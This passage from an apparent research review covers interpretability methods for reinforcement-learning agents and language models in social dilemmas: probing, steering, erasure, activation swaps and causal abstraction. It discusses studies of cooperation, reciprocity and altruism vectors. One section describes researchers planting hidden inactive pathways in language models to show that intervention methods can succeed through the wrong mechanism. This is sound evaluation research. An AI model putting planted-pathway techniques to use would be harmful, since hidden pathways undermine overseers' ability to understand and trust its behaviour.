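Exchange agents need one more comparison, because their value head predicts a mixture of both players' rewards. If the probe's prediction also rises when only the agent's own prospects improve, the probe is probably decoding that mixture. The selfish agents should not show the pattern in the last row, since they gain nothing from remembering the colour. If they show it as strongly as the exchange agents do, the network is combining the two inputs incidentally, as an untrained network can. Even a clear difference between the groups would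 show only that the reward is decodable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

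## Whether the agent uses what a probe can read

A probe can pass every control and still show only that the hidden state contains a variable. The agent may choose all its actions without using that variable. In the invented two-unit network that played tit-for-tat, for example, a probe could read one of the partner's older moves from the second unit, but the network's moves depended only on the first unit.

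A larger network can store far more information that doesn't affect its current action scores. If an agent has 128 hidden units and eight actions, the weight matrix of its action head has only eight rows, so h can change in at least 120 independent directions without altering any action's score. A probe can read a variable stored along any of them. A change in these directions may still affect later actions, because the recurrent layer carries the hidden state forward and mixes it with new observations.

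To find out whether it matters, researchers alter the hidden state while the network runs and watch what the agent does.

### Steering along the probe's direction

Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state.

1. The researcher trains a probe, for instance for "the partner defected", and takes its weight vector w.
2. At a chosen step, the researcher replaces h with h + αw. The number α sets the strength and the sign of the push.
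3. The network runs on, and the researcher compares its actions with those of an unaltered run.
4. The researcher repeats this with random vectors of the same length.

If the agent uses the information along w to reciprocate, a positive α should make it defect more and a negative α should make it cooperate more. In the two-unit network, the state after a partner's cooperation is (0.8, 0.5). Adding −1.7 to the first unit changes this to (−0.9, 0.5), which is close to the state after a real defection, and the network defects. Adding any amount to the second unit doesn't change the network's moves.

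Steering can fail even when the agent uses the variable, because the best direction for reading a variable may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose m is the partner's last move (1 for cooperation, −1 for defection), one hidden unit holds m + n, and another holds n, where n is unrelated noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, which gives m exactly, so its direction is w = (1, −1). If the action head adds the two units, the result is m + 2n, so the agent's action depends on m. But steering along w raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves their sum unchanged. The difference between the average hidden states after cooperation and after defection is (2, 0), and steering along that vector works because it changes the sum.

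Results from language models also call for caution in interpreting failed steering. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as random vectors, but swapping in the whole state from another run redirected the action in 20.8%. Random vectors can also help show whether an intervention can affect the output at all. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), steering a language model's representation of whose turn it was in a board game never changed its move from one player's to the other's. Very large random vectors did disrupt its output, so interventions at that point could have an effect.

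Adding a vector also moves the hidden state in a straight line, which may take it to a state the network doesn't normally reach. For example, an agent that alternates between cleaning and eating on a fixed schedule might store the time as a position on a circle. The midpoint between two opposite times is the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares this kind of steering with steering along the curved surface on which natural activations lie.

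### Erasing the direction

Erasure removes whatever varies along w. If h̄ is the average hidden state, the researcher replaces h with

h′ = h − [w·(h − h̄) / |w|²] w

and the original probe then gives the same output at every step. If the agent needs the record of its partner's defections in order to retaliate, its retaliation should disappear while it goes on playing normally otherwise.

Other directions may carry the same information, so the researcher has to train a new probe on the altered states. If the new probe succeeds, unchanged behaviour is only weak evidence that the agent doesn't use the information. The researcher can keep erasing directions and training new probes, but each round removes more of the other information in the network. In a recurrent agent, the researcher also has to repeat the erasure at every time step, or the network may reconstruct the variable from what remains.

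A change in behaviour is also ambiguous, because an intervention has the same confounds as the probe that supplied its direction. For example, if an agent stores only apple density, a probe for the co-player's reward may be picking up that density instead. Erasing the probe's direction would then remove the agent's information about apples and probably ruin its harvesting, and steering along the direction would change the harvesting too. Both results would look like evidence that the agent uses its co-player's reward.

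Erasure also gives the agent no alternative value to act on. In the two-unit tit-for-tat network, replacing the first unit with its average could leave it near zero, between its values for "cooperate" and "defect". The network never reaches that state in play, and its next move would depend on arbitrary details of its training.

### Swapping hidden states between episodes

A swap, or activation patch, copies part of the hidden state from a source episode into a target episode at a chosen step. The agent then continues in the target's world. If w has length 1, the swap along it is

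ĥ = h_target + [w·(h_source − h_target)] w

This copies a value that the network really produced, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength.

Copying a recurrent agent's entire memory from one episode into another provides almost no evidence that the agent uses a particular variable, because an agent with the complete memory from the source episode (both vectors, if it is an LSTM) must act as if it had gone through that episode. The test is informative when it copies only the part of memory thought to hold the variable.

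That part may need more than one direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the general formula:

ĥ = A⁻¹[(I − D) A h_target + D A h_source]

The matrix A rewrites the hidden state in new coordinates, and D has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to copy and zeros elsewhere. A method called distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts A until the swaps produce the actions that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Because A is fitted to produce those actions, the researcher has to test it on new episodes.

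A network can represent different agents separately and use each representation. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict sequences produced by interacting agents. Replacing the representation of either agent's state with that of a different state moved the predictions about 98% of the way to those the new state implied. These networks learned by prediction, so the result is weak evidence about what agents learn from reward.

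### Testing a whole causal hypothesis

Researchers can also use swaps to test a complete account of how the network reaches its decision, rather than a single variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the framework for this, which is called causal abstraction. The researcher writes the account as a small program, matches each of its variables to a part of the hidden state, and makes the same swaps in both. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers can in practice expect only approximate agreement with large networks.

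Tit-for-two-tats shows why this is stronger than matching behaviour. One program stores the partner's last two moves and defects if both were defections. Another stores only the number of the partner's consecutive defections, yet makes the same moves in every ordinary game.

Suppose the partner cooperated and then defected in the target episode, and defected and then cooperated in the source. Both programs cooperate after either history. But if the researcher copies only the older move from the source to the target, the first program has two defections in memory and defects. The second program has no older move to copy. Its count is zero both after "defect, cooperate" and after two cooperations, so sources with these two histories always have the same effect.

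A swap that has no effect on the network would score 75% if all moves are equally likely, so the accuracy should be compared with that baseline. Copying the older move should change the first program's action only when the last move was a defection and the older moves differ, which is one case in four. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the cases in which the predicted action changes.

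Agreement is also easy to get if the researcher allows too complicated a mapping between program and network. Grant and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues suggesting that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough nonlinear mapping can align any program with a network. This is a good reason to keep A linear.

### States the network never reaches

Any of these interventions can create a hidden state that no real episode would produce. In a simple geometrical example from Grant and colleagues, natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found that three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, produced unnatural states in practice.

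The departure is harmless for claims about behaviour if it doesn't affect later layers. But if the altered state activates a pathway that the network doesn't use in normal play, the agent may do what the hypothesis predicts for a reason unrelated to how it normally decides.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this problem by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on the altered models, using a task of choosing between "he" and "she". With the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of the method's successful swaps worked mostly through those pathways.

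Measuring how far the altered state lies from natural ones didn't work as a safeguard. On that task, two standard distance measures ranked interventions that succeeded through the wrong pathway as more natural than genuine successes. A better test kept the activity of later layers within its normal range and checked whether the decision stayed the same. It worked well when individual units had left their normal range, but less reliably when only the combination of values was unusual.

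The planted pathways were a worst case. In unmodified versions of three of the models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of such a pathway. In the unmodified fourth model, the figure was about 30% in one verb-agreement test, where Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the directions known to matter from the search. Nobody appears to have made the same measurements in recurrent game-playing agents.

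### A Sokoban agent that uses its plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the most complete evidence that an agent trained on reward uses the information a probe can read from it. The task involves a single agent, so the paper is relevant to social dilemmas only as a demonstration of method.

In Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid, and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and no built-in planner or model of the game.

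Bush and colleagues probed each square for two facts about the future:

- whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction;
- whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction.

Each fact has five possible values (four directions and "never"), so a linear probe on one square has only 160 weights. The researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which averages performance over the five values, because "never" is the right answer for so many squares that plain accuracy would overstate how well the probes do. The probes far outperformed the same kind of probe on the raw observation. When the researchers forced the agent to stand still for five steps before it acted, the decoded plans became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent refined them during those steps.

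Bush and colleagues tested the intervention on levels built with a short and a long route to the solution. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so merely confusing the agent would not count. There were 200 levels of each type.

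| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way: probe vectors | Random vectors | Agent pushes the box the long way: probe vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on average, but their results varied widely. For the walking task, the standard deviation across five sets was over 30 percentage points in every layer, so a researcher who tried only one random vector could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The probe vectors still did better in every comparison, and in the examples shown, the decoded plan changed along with the route.

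According to *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), Jenner and colleagues used the same combination of probing and intervention on the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They found that it encodes good moves several turns ahead and that its output depends on this information in some positions.

Two features of the Sokoban study would be hard to reproduce in a social dilemma. The network's layout matches the board, so the researchers knew where to add each vector, whereas an ordinary 128-unit memory has no assigned place for a co-player. The decoded variables were also the agent's own future moves and their effects, which are closely tied to its choice of action. A record of a co-player's behavior would need more processing before it affected what the agent does.

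### A corridor experiment with the opposite result

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (Cao, 2026) adapted the method to two agents. They start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and have to reach goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but not the other's, and colliding incurs a penalty. The network was a modified version of the Sokoban architecture.

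A probe that predicted the partner's corridor from one agent's hidden state scored an F1 of 0.344 at the start, which is chance level, and 0.903 by step five. Cao then added the probe's vector for a corridor to the hidden state during an episode. This slightly shifted the agent's action probabilities at that step but did not change its longer-run behaviour. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

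Cao suggests that the probe found a direction other than the one the policy uses, as in the two-unit example with noise above. Alternatively, the agent may have corrected the false estimate when it saw its partner again at the next step, as an agent that tracks its partner's goal properly should. It may also have had little use for the estimate, since its own goal stayed the same and the partner's corridor mattered mainly for avoiding a collision. A test would be more informative if a change in the partner's goal changed which corridor the agent should take.

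This is one researcher's blog post about a small experiment, and the evidence for a representation also has gaps. By step five the partner may be visibly heading for its corridor, so the probe could be picking up what the agent currently sees. The post reports no probe on the raw observation to check this. Both agents also shared one set of weights, which Cao considers a serious confound.

In a follow-up with ready-made Overcooked agents, injecting a probe's vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. Cao could not tell why. The score would likely fall if the agent used the variable, but also if the injection simply damaged the agent's processing.

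### Policies built around named concepts

Researchers can avoid searching for a direction by assigning the variable a place in advance. A concept bottleneck policy first estimates a list of named concepts from the observation and then chooses its action from those estimates alone. Training minimises

L = L_reward + λ L_concept

where L_concept measures the errors in the estimates, using true values from the simulator. Overwriting an estimate then shows how much the policy relies on it. It cannot show that agents would form the concept by themselves, because training imposed it.

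*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a dissertation by Niko Grupen, applied this design to Clean Up. The concepts were the agents' positions and orientations and the positions of the nearest apple and the nearest pollution. One agent's success depended on its estimates of the nearest pollution's position and of the orientation of another player, Agent 4. Agent 4 regularly left the orchard to clean the river, and the first agent then moved into the vacated area to eat the new apples. When Grupen overwrote either estimate, the first agent's behaviour broke down and it collided with a third player.

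So this agent used information about a co-player to exploit that player's cleaning. The experiment could not have found reciprocity based on memory, because the policy had no memory and its concepts included neither rewards nor past contributions. When Grupen replaced all the estimates with the true values, reward fell slightly, which suggests that the estimates carried a little information beyond their labels.

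The concepts an agent relies on can depend on which ones the designer provides. In a cooperative cooking game, a coordinating pair did much worse when Grupen overwrote the teammate's orientation, but not when he overwrote its other features. The drop persisted when he used orientations common in normal play, so unnatural inputs were not the cause. But when he trained new agents without the orientation concept, they relied on whether the teammate was holding soup. An agent that relies on "past defections" in a bottleneck might also have used something else if given a different list of concepts.

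*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) includes a co-player type, the attackers' strategy, among its concepts. In its game of tag, a trained team defends a goal against attackers that sweep in from the left, sweep in from the right or move at random. When the researchers overwrote the defenders' estimate of this strategy, the defenders moved towards the side the new estimate indicated. Causal use requires this response, but the game is a contest between teams rather than a social dilemma.

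Correcting the estimates can also improve play. With five players a side, the defenders won 78% of games unaided and 86% when the researchers replaced wrong estimates with true values. With real robots, whose movements differed from the simulation, the win rate rose from 25% to 95% over 20 games. However, correcting more of the estimates did not always raise the win rate. The robots won 80% of games with corrected orientations and positions. They won 60% when the researchers also corrected the target and whether it was in range, but not the strategy. With so few games, this drop may be chance, but a mixture of true and false estimates may also be harder to act on.

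### A swap test for reciprocity

No published study appears to have made such swaps in an agent that reciprocates in a social dilemma. Poupart and colleagues suggest that steering could make agents more cooperative, but they report no experiments. The following design tests whether an agent retaliates because of what its partner did, what it expects its partner to do next, or its own low reward.

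In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating agent's memory of its partner's defection is also a memory of a bad payoff. A lottery can separate the two memories. Each player has a chance of winning a prize worth 5: 60% if both cooperate, 20% if both defect, 100% for a lone defector and 0% for a lone cooperator. The average payoffs are still 3, 1, 5 and 0, but an agent that cooperates with a cooperator now wins nothing in 40% of rounds, the same payoff it would get if its partner had defected.

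After the agent sees the partner's move and its own prize, several blank steps pass before the next choice, so the agent can use the result only if it remembers it. In half the rounds, a light then shows the move the partner has already committed to. The blank steps and the light are present throughout training, and the partners vary so that the agent has a reason to learn about them.

1. The researcher checks that the trained agent retaliates at all. If it always defects, there is nothing to explain.
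2. The researcher collects pairs of episodes with the same history up to the last round. In that round, the agent cooperated and won nothing, and the partner won the prize. The partner defected in the source and cooperated in the target. Both players' rewards are therefore equal across the pair.
3. On some of these pairs, the researcher finds the part of the memory that carries the partner's last move.
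4. On new pairs, the researcher copies that part from source to target during the blank steps and records the agent's next move.
5. For comparison, the researcher copies the same part from another episode in which the partner cooperated, and copies random directions of the same number.

A second kind of swap tests whether the agent uses its memory of its own reward. The partner cooperated in both the source and target episodes, but the agent won the prize only in the target. The researcher finds the part of the memory that records whether the agent won the prize and copies it from the source into the target.

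| What drives retaliation | Memory of a defection, no light | Memory of a defection, light shows cooperation | Memory of winning nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's past defection | More defection | More defection | No change |
| A forecast that the partner will defect | More defection | No change | No change |
| The agent's own low reward | No change | No change | More defection |

The size of the effect matters too. If the agent defects in 10% of target episodes and 70% of source episodes, and the swap raises defection in target episodes to 55%, then the copied part accounts for (55 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 75%, of the difference. The reverse swap, from target to source, should make the agent forgive.

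The researcher can learn much of this from the agent's behavior alone. An agent that responds only to its own reward would act the same in the source and target of the first kind of pair, even without a swap. The swap also tests the probe. If the agent retaliates in ordinary play, but copying the part that the probe reads has no effect, the probe has probably found a duplicate of the record that the agent doesn't use.

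Even when past rewards are equal, a remembered defection may lower the agent's estimate of its own future reward. The agent may defect for that reason, even when the light shows that the partner will cooperate this time. The researcher can read the estimate from the value head and check whether it changes with the swap. If it does, a further swap that restores the estimate but keeps the memory of the defection would show whether the agent still retaliates.

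## Language models playing repeated games

Researchers have also probed and steered language models playing prisoner's dilemmas and related games. The recurrent agents discussed so far store the history of play in a hidden state, whereas language models have it in their prompt. Language models have also already learned associations with move names such as "cooperate" and "defect" from their training text.

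A recurrent agent sees each round once and has to carry whatever it will need later in its hidden state. A language model receives the whole game as text every time it moves, including the rules, the payoffs and a line for each past round. At each word, every layer of the model adds to a running vector called the residual stream, and the vector at the last word of the prompt determines the answer. The model's hidden state passes from layer to layer instead of from round to round. Because the model can read any earlier line, it doesn't need to compress the past into a record.

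Language models also learn mainly from text, and none of the studies below trained a model on the game it played. In Melting Pot, cleaning and zapping are numbered outputs, and an agent learns their value only from reward. A language model's training text contains the words "cooperate" and "defect" many times, sometimes in discussions of this same game, so the model could choose an option because of its name, whatever the payoffs are.

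Two of the four studies used repeated games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) gave models a history of up to 30 rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) had models play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. The other two studies used single decisions. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) steered a model towards altruism and forgiveness, and *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the internal features behind a model's gifts of money.

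| Study | Models opened up | Repeated? | Social dilemma? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B | Yes, but the opponent never reacts | Only if the random payoffs happen to form one |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Llama-3-8B, with some checks on two larger models | Yes | Yes |
| Sun and Zhang | Qwen 2.5-7B | No, though some prompts describe past rounds | The prisoner's dilemma, one of several games |
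| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | No | The Public Goods Game, one of several games |

All of these are open-weight models, because outsiders cannot read the hidden states of closed ones. The findings may not hold for the larger models that companies now deploy.

### Three explanations of a cooperative answer

A language model that answers "Cooperate" may have *cooperative intent*, meaning that it favours the move because it benefits the co-player. It may instead have a *trait of tone*, a kind or cautious writing style that may or may not extend to its choices. Or it may show a *response to a word*, in which something in the game's wording makes one answer more likely and the payoffs have little effect.

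An experimenter can separate these by rewriting the game. The table assumes a model that cooperates in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

| Change to the game | Cooperative intent | Trait of tone | Response to a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moves become "Circle" and "Square" | Still picks the helpful move | Still writes kindly; the choice could go either way | The preference disappears |
| The names change places, so "Defect" is the helpful move | Picks "Defect" | Still writes kindly; the choice could go either way | Picks "Cooperate" |
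| Neither move affects the co-player any more | The preference disappears | Still writes kindly | Still picks "Cooperate" |

Cooperative intent in this sense requires the model to give weight to the co-player's payoff when choosing actions, not just represent it. It differs from reciprocity because it doesn't depend on how the co-player has behaved.

### Estimating an opponent's strategy

In the repeated games of Sobotka and colleagues, each player chooses A or B, and the payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 10. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability regardless of the model's moves, so the model has nothing to reciprocate. The researchers generated the whole history at random, including the moves presented in the prompt as the model's own.

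They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last word of the prompt and compared them with the model's statements when it was given the same history and asked for the opponent's probabilities. They did the same for hidden quantities in a poker game and a party game about a secret word. The probes were more accurate than the statements for four of the five quantities. The exception was the secret word, for which they had no trained probe and instead measured how closely the hidden state matched the model's own vector for each word.

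A linear predictor that used only the information in the prompt came close to the probe on the opponent's probability of playing A. This is unsurprising, since that probability is close to a simple count of past moves. The same predictor stayed near chance on the opponent's type. Here the prompt describes two possible opponents, and the model has to work out which one it is facing. In one example, the first type plays A with probability p₁ = 0.28 and the second with probability p₂ = 0.63. If the opponent has played A in k of n rounds, the evidence for the first type over the second is

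k · ln(p₁/p₂) + (n − k) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂))

For six A's in ten rounds this is −2.2, or odds of about nine to one for the second type. If the order of the two types in the prompt is swapped, the same history favours the first type. With only two A's in ten rounds, the evidence favours the first type in the original order and the second type in the swapped order. No fixed weighting of the numbers in the prompt can give the right answer in all four cases, so a linear probe that recovers the type from the hidden state is using something the network has computed.

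A comparison between layers supports this. The researchers measured how many bits the hidden states save when transmitting the co-player's type for each game. The early layers of all three models saved none, although they process the same prompt. Layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B shortened the message by a factor of 1.85. The later layers therefore hold an estimate of the co-player's type and not just its record.

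The probes decoded that estimate less accurately when the inference took more steps. With the larger models, they were right more than 75% of the time when each type had a single strategy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "red" rounds and another for "blue" rounds. In a third version, the types differed in their payoffs, and the model had to derive how each type would play. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

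This third version comes closest to testing whether a language model represents another player's reward function. The opponent's type was harder to decode here, partly because the opponent's play gives only weak evidence of it. In the example that Sobotka and colleagues print, the opponent plays A 51% of the time under one payoff table and 70% under the other, so even a perfect observer would identify the type only about 78% of the time after 15 rounds. The models also seem not to have needed the type to play well. In a separate test of their play, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best response in 94% of these games and Qwen3 32B in 86%, more than in the versions where the type was easier to decode. The researchers suggest that the models may have acted directly on the payoffs and the history.

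The estimates also became less responsive as games went on. In the example with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63, each A should shift the evidence by −0.81 and each B by +0.67. The shifts the probes measured were about the right size in early rounds, but by round 10 they were too small, and their correlation with the correct shifts had fallen by more than half. In Llama 3.1 70B at round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode, and the middle ones were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues warn that an opponent could exploit this by misbehaving only in the middle of the game. However, they measured how quickly a probe learned to read each move, which may differ from how much that move affects the model's choice.

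#### From estimate to choice

To test whether the models use their estimates, the researchers steered the hidden state along the probe's weights, towards a different opponent strategy. In about 70% of trials in the repeated games, the model's action probabilities then moved closer to those it gives when it really faces that strategy, where chance is 50%. In poker, gpt-oss 20B was at about chance.

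The estimate therefore has some causal influence. The effect may be weak because the models make little use of the estimate, or only because the probe's direction is a poor one for steering them.

Another result avoids the problem because it involves no intervention. The researchers calculated the best response to the opponent's strategy, as decoded by the probe, and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games. That figure makes the models look worse than they are, because it compares a definite choice with a set of probabilities, so even a model that gives the better move a probability of 99% falls slightly short. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B gained only 34.4% of the difference between random and optimal play. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only the model's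 most likely move.

The comparison assumes that the model is playing for its own points, as its prompt instructs. A generous model would also earn less than it could. In one sample prompt, if the opponent plays A, the model earns 5.4 fewer points by choosing A instead of B, and the opponent earns 2.7 more. If the opponent plays B, the model earns 3.5 fewer points by choosing A, and the opponent earns 3.6 more. A model that chose A in this game would appear to be making a sacrifice.

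A preference for the letter A is a simpler explanation for at least some such choices. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded strategy, but when B was the best response, its probability was lower and varied widely. The models still preferred the letter A after the researchers reversed the order of the options. This preference would look like generosity in some games and greed in others, and these experiments give no evidence of cooperative intent in either case.

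Researchers can test closed models only through their behaviour. Sobotka and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 mini's shortfall largely disappeared in games with two moves but returned in games with three.

### A late surge towards "Cooperate"

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. When models had to answer with one word and played against copies of themselves, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round, while Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds.

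The researchers summarise each game by its distance from mutual defection. If the two players cooperate in shares x and y of the rounds, this distance is

d = √(2x² + 2y²)

The distance is 0 if both players always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. When one of the larger models played Llama-3-8B, the average distance was between 0.07 and 0.09. At 0.09, neither player can have cooperated in more than about 6% of rounds, or three out of 50. So the larger models cooperated with cooperators and almost immediately stopped cooperating with a defector. This behavior matches direct reciprocity, and both tit-for-tat and grim would produce it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe it as a best response to a defector. They did not examine the models' internals during these games.

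#### What the probe and the layers show

For the experiments on the model's internals, the researchers wrote 100 prompts with invented histories of 5 to 24 rounds. In half of them both players had always defected, and in the other half the opponent had always cooperated. A probe on Llama-3-8B told the two kinds of history apart with an accuracy of 1.000 at every layer. The researchers point out that the two kinds were perfectly separable by construction. A single line of the history is enough to distinguish them, so the score shows only that the opponent's move reaches the hidden state. The model's most likely answer was "Defect" on all 100 prompts.

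They then used the logit lens, which treats the hidden state at an intermediate layer as if it came from the final layer and converts it into probabilities for the two answers. In Llama-3-8B, "Defect" was the more probable answer through layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose sharply to 0.952 at layer 30 and dropped to 0.393 at the final layer. Two larger models had a similar sharp late rise.

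| Model | Late peak for "Cooperate" | Final probability | d, one-word answers | d, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.952 | 0.393 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.970 | 0.821 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 | 0.589 | 2.00 | 0.29 |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos claim that the final probabilities of cooperating rank the models in the same order as their behaviour with step-by-step reasoning, the format these prompts use, but this is inconsistent with their own results. They describe Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 with step-by-step reasoning as full cooperation, but by their definition it means mutual defection. Llama-3-70B therefore had the highest final probability of cooperating but defected most. The final probabilities fit the models' one-word answers better, although those answers cannot rank the two larger models because both cooperated every time.

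These curves come from the prompts in which both players had always defected. A reciprocating player has no reason to lean towards cooperation after such a history, so the surge probably doesn't reflect reciprocity. In another test that also counts against reciprocity, the researchers switched off the five attention heads (the parts of a layer that look back at earlier words) that focused most on the opponent's past moves. The probability of cooperating changed by only 0.041, compared with 0.220 when they switched off all the heads in one layer. However, other heads could still carry information about the opponent's past moves.

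#### One direction that controls the choice

The most striking result comes from clamping, which is like a swap along a single direction v, except that the researcher chooses the new value, c, instead of copying it from another episode. The researchers clamped Llama-3-8B at one layer and only at the last word. As they raised c from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperating rose at every step, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model's text remained fluent.

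Although v controls the choice, it is unclear what it represents. They had extracted and saved v earlier, using the average difference between two sets of hidden states. When they repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the resulting directions were almost identical to each other but nearly at right angles to v. Clamping along a new direction raised the probability of cooperating to 0.51 at most.

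The effect of v in another game counts against the idea that it represents cooperative intent. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt the stag, a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, and a player who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting the stag is the cooperative choice because it succeeds only if both players choose it. Adding v, which makes the model cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, moved it towards the hare, whereas a direction for cooperative intent should have moved it towards the stag. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos reasonably cite this result as evidence that v does more than encode the word "Defect".

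#### Changing the words

The researchers also rewrote the prompt step by step without changing the game's structure. The table shows the share of rounds in which the first player cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without the sentence that gives the equilibrium | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
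| Also without the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also with every payoff x changed to 2x + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

The larger models almost always cooperated when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but became erratic when the moves had neutral labels. The late surge in Llama-3-8B also disappeared with neutral labels. In six other randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39% of the time.

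Renaming the moves indicates that the larger models' unbroken cooperation is a response to the word "Cooperate". Some cooperation remained under the neutral labels, but it varied so much between runs that it is weak evidence of a stable tendency to cooperate. Swapping the two names would be a stronger test than removing them, because a model that intends to cooperate would then choose the move labelled "Defect", while a model responding to the word would still choose "Cooperate". The effect of label order also needs checking, because the original prompt lists "Cooperate" first, and in the neutral games the pattern across layers depended on which label came first.

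Llama-3-8B is the odd case. Its cooperation rose from 2% to 100% over the first four rows, while its pattern across layers hardly changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude from this that the model defects because it recognises the named game. The result also means that the pattern they measured does not explain the model's behaviour, perhaps because the internal experiments used plain text and the games used the model's normal chat format.

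The surge appears to come from learning to predict text. An earlier version of the analysis found it in the base model, which had no instruction training. The surge was stronger there and had no final drop. The researchers suggest that the model absorbed it from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but say they have not tested this.

### Steering altruism and forgiveness

Sun and Zhang started from traits instead of games. They had one language model write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping colleagues. Qwen 2.5-7B answered each dilemma under five instructions to emphasise helping others and five to emphasise self-interest. A third model rated the answers for altruism, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the two answers clearly differed. The altruism vector is the average difference between the hidden states of the paired answers:

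x = (1/|S|) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

where S is the set of pairs, and Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average hidden states over the altruistic and the self-interested answer.

They added multiples of this vector while the model played one-shot games. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. The model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with three times the vector. Strategy does not explain this giving, because the recipient cannot reward or punish the giver. The largest gifts also exceed an equal split. Of the results in the four studies, this one looks most like giving weight to another's payoff.

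The vector also changed how the model wrote. At a steering strength of 3, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer in the Dictator Game, compared with 0.02 times without steering. At a strength of −3, "utility" appeared 1.5 times, up from 0.2. This is consistent with the vector being derived from essays that differ in what they emphasise. A model that has just argued for kindness may give more only to stay consistent with its argument. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also cite Ma, who shifted giving in the Dictator Game with vectors for demographic traits. An increase in giving is therefore not enough to show that a vector represents altruism.

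Two results suggest that steering mainly affects the model's tone. In the Apology Game, where the model has cost another player $100 and chooses how much to repay, steering tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half. Sun and Zhang also built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in games where the prompt described an earlier betrayal. In one, the other player had kept all the money that the model entrusted to it, and the model had to decide how much to send this time. With stronger steering, the model sent less, even though the rating model judged its answers more forgiving. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and offered around $30 as a careful first step. The model also combined forgiving words with less forgiving choices in a game about paying to punish a partner and in one about choosing between partners.

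Measuring forgiveness from the text alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about these choices. The prompts describe past rounds, but the model makes only one decision per prompt, so the experiment cannot show whether it would resume cooperation as a game continued.

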